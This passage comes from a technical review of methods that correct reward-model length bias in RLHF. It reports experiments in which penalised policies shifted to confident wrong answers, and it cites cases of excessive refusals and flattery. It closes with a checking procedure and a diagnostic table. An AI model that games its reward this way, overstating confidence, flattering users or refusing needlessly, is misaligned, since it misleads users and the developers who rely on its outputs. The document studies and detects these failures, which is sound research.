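The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. Someone has to measure true quality, which is usually what the reward model was trained to do. The developer has to list the irrelevant features in advance, and a policy can exploit one that is not on the list. No feature may be an exact duplicate of others, which is another reason to merge duplicate attributes first. The theorem compares only averages, so it can't detect a policy that becomes overconfident on half its prompts and equally underconfident on the rest.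 With real samples, a developer also needs a margin of error around each average.

Length doesn't fit the definitions well because it is partly informative. Lamparth and colleagues treat partly informative features as relevant, so their method doesn't count a shift towards length as substitution and will miss some cases of it.

### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

To test for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens. They trained four policies with different random seeds at each of $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8.

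They then tested the policies on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and 1,000 from TriviaQA, where the model writes a short answer and states the probability that it is right. To measure flattery, they questioned the model's answers and counted how often it abandoned a correct one.

| | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
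| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Share of correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, and MMLU accuracy didn't fall. But with the stronger penalty, TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 percentage points while stated confidence rose. A developer who checked only response length and MMLU would have missed both changes. Training without a penalty left TriviaQA accuracy and stated confidence almost unchanged, so reinforcement learning alone was not the cause. Flattery showed no significant trend.

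Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that hedging takes words. Reward models tend to favour confident answers, and Fein and colleagues found that some score a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one. A length penalty lowers the reward for hedging further, so the policy stops hedging.

The experiment doesn't establish that explanation, though it is plausible. At $\lambda=8$ the gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 43 points, compared with 24 at $\lambda=0$. Falling accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 added points and rising confidence for 4. The penalty may have damaged factual recall in some other way, while stated confidence didn't fall to match. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward depended on confidence in the trained policies' responses, though they suggest a within-prompt regression that would test this. They didn't measure refusals either.

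The size of the loss is also uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda=8$ runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Sampling error from using 1,000 questions would move one run's accuracy by only about 0.03 either way, so most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the four runs. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and nobody seems to have replicated it independently yet.

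Lamparth and colleagues cite two earlier cases that are broadly similar. Miao and others trained three larger models with a fixed length penalty, and the policies' win rates still declined late in training. The remaining fault appeared to be excessive refusals. Wu and others used separate rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness. When they raised the weight on relevance, the responses became shorter and the other two rewards fell. This case is the closest to a multi-attribute weighted sum, but it lacks an outside measure of quality.

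### Length calibration on five reward models

In the re-test by Lamparth and colleagues reported earlier, where five reward models each picked the best of 64 responses, post-hoc calibration nearly removed the pooled correlation between reward and length. Among responses to the same prompt, the results varied by reward model:

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | Same, GSM8K | Win rate against uncorrected choices, AlpacaEval | Accuracy, GSM8K |
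|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.30 → 0.02 | 50.4% | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (RewardBench 2) | −0.06 → −0.10 | 0.03 → 0.15 | 48.7% | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.13 → −0.07 | 0.02 → 0.11 | 50.1% | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.07 → −0.14 | −0.01 → 0.13 | 48.2% | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.09 → −0.23 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 51.2% | 65.8% → 66.2% |

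After calibration, the four newer reward models favoured shorter responses on AlpacaEval and longer ones on GSM8K. A single adjustment to the penalty would reduce one of these biases and increase the other.

The harm was mostly small. All the win rates were within two percentage points of 50%, and only one model lost more than a point of accuracy on GSM8K. The test also used the calibration at its default strength, without adjusting it for each reward model. Huang and colleagues obtained clear gains after full preference training, as reported earlier.

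This re-test is only weak evidence for the theorem, because a developer could have found most of the fault in the audit data by calculating the correlation within prompts instead of across them. The length-penalty experiment is closer to an example of a problem that appears only after training.

### When the remaining length dependence drives training

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows how strongly a policy can respond to the dependence that remains after a correction. It trains a policy with a score that originally favoured short responses. The correction changed the score's correlation with length from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct responses and from −0.32 to +0.22 among incorrect ones. Pooling correct and incorrect responses could make the two remaining correlations partly cancel.

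The paper then reports four training runs that used the score directly as the reward, each applying more of the correction than the last. Response length fell by 35.2% without the correction and rose by 33.6% with the full correction. It stayed roughly stable only at an intermediate strength, changing by −4.2% in the second run and +12.8% in the third.

Length alone doesn't show whether a correction has gone too far, because some responses should be long. *BA-DPO* (2026) adds a second measure for policies trained with DPO on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences. It compares how well a policy's implicit reward predicts people's choices when two responses differ in length and when they don't. Ordinary DPO made responses 68 to 96 tokens longer, with gaps of 0.09 and 0.13 on this measure. R-DPO, the variant with a fixed length penalty, removed 77% to 89% of the added length, but its gap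 was −0.04 because the policy now favoured the shorter response too often. R-DPO would have looked like the better correction by token count alone.

### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward bias, and none reported enough to establish a clean success. Five showed lower quality in at least one setting, although the evidence for two comes from the re-test above. Twelve reported higher quality from the trained policy or its selected responses, but didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution. The other 13 did not report the correction's separate effect on policy quality. ArmoRM is in this group because its developers did not train a policy with it. None of the 30 works measured the trained policy's confidence.

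A missing measurement doesn't show that a correction failed, and several results are encouraging. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* reports higher length-controlled win rates and shorter responses in all seven settings tested, including best-of-N, DPO and GRPO. Scores on two broader benchmarks also rose after DPO. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee trained a reward model on pairs that separate content from verbosity. The resulting policy's length-controlled win rate rose from 19% to 37%, and its responses got shorter.

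Some successes haven't transferred to other set-ups. ODIN, which uses separate heads for quality and length, beat ordinary reward models in its developers' comparisons of equal-length responses. But when Kim and colleagues trained their own version, its win rate was 12%, compared with 19% for the uncorrected reward. Their ODIN policy also did worse than its starting model, which had a win rate of 17%, so the training itself may have failed.

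Length penalties don't always reduce accuracy either. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that rewarding brevity only in correct answers made responses shorter and more accurate than rewarding it in all answers. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve easy math problems with 90% less reasoning, but that accuracy collapses if the penalty is too strong. In both cases a program could check the answers, so sounding confident didn't earn a wrong answer any reward, a protection that rewards for open-ended responses lack.

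*BiasReducer* (2026) tests its correction with best-of-N selection and GRPO, starting from two models from different families. Its GRPO comparison reports quality, unnecessary verbosity, flattery and word count. These measures cover much of what Lamparth and colleagues recommend, but leave out stated confidence.

### A procedure for the check

The following procedure adapts their recommendations to a multi-attribute reward.

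1. Choose at least two starting models from different families. For each, compare the original reward with the corrected one, using the same prompts and training settings. Test the starting model as well, because it shows which changes come from training in general.
2. Begin with best-of-N. Sample 64 responses to each of several hundred prompts, and let each reward pick its favourite. Both rewards can score the same candidates, so this costs little. It only reveals faults in responses that the starting model already writes.
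3. Follow with a short training run for each reward, using several seeds.
4. Score the responses from every policy on all attributes, including any that the correction dropped or merged, and on length, stated confidence, flattery, refusals and an outside measure of correctness.
5. Compare the averages, with error bars that include the variation between seeds.
6. Re-estimate the correlations and effective weights on the new responses, within prompts.

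The hardest part is measuring correctness independently of the reward. Questions with known answers are the safest choice, and they should include open-ended ones, because the loss showed up on TriviaQA but not on MMLU. For other tasks, a developer needs human ratings or a judge that doesn't use the same rubric as the reward. In a study by Mahmoud and others that Lamparth and colleagues cite, a weak judge supplied the rubric reward. Stronger judges rejected 39% of the criteria it newly marked as satisfied early in training, and 65% later.

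Sample size limits what the check can detect. With 1,000 questions and accuracy near 50%, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 2.2 points, without counting variation between seeds. A loss of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance. Rare faults need their own test prompts, such as questions about drug doses.

Checking individual attributes is as important as checking the outside features. In the rubric experiment described earlier, conciseness fell while the total reward rose, and the drop was visible only in the separate scores. The reward heads may also have the same bias that the developer is trying to correct, so a head's score shouldn't be used as the measure of correctness.

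### Which pattern indicates which failure

The changes in this table are measured from the policy trained on the original reward to the one trained on the corrected reward. The example is a length correction.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls, and confidence, flattery or refusals rise | Substitution | Regress the reward on that feature within prompts, holding length constant |
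| Accuracy falls, and no other tracked feature changes | Overcorrection, or substitution onto an untracked feature | Repeat with a fraction of the correction, and read the responses that got worse |
| Accuracy rises, and another feature changes | Success with side effects | Train for longer and see whether accuracy later falls |
| Nothing changes, including length | No effect | Measure the KL distance between the two policies |
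| Within prompts, the reward's correlation with length changes sign | Length dependence in the opposite direction | Test pairs in which the longer response is better because of its content |
| The two starting models give different results | The features occur together differently in their responses | Estimate the correction separately for each model |
| The spread of the reward changes | A change of scale, possibly mixed with other effects | Rescale the corrected reward to its original standard deviation and repeat |

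When a penalty overcorrects, training with only part of it helps to explain why. A developer can train with a quarter, a half and three quarters of the penalty, keeping everything else fixed. If one of these policies has higher true quality than the policy trained on the original reward, the full penalty was too large. If none does, the penalty is probably removing credit for something useful, such as a necessary step, and a smaller penalty will only do less damage. In that case, the developer needs a correction that distinguishes padding from content.

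The usual remedy for substitution is to correct the second feature too. But removing length and confidence together on audit data has the same weakness as removing length alone, because the policy may turn to a third feature. After each new correction, the developer should repeat the check, read the responses, and add any fault found there to the list of tracked features.
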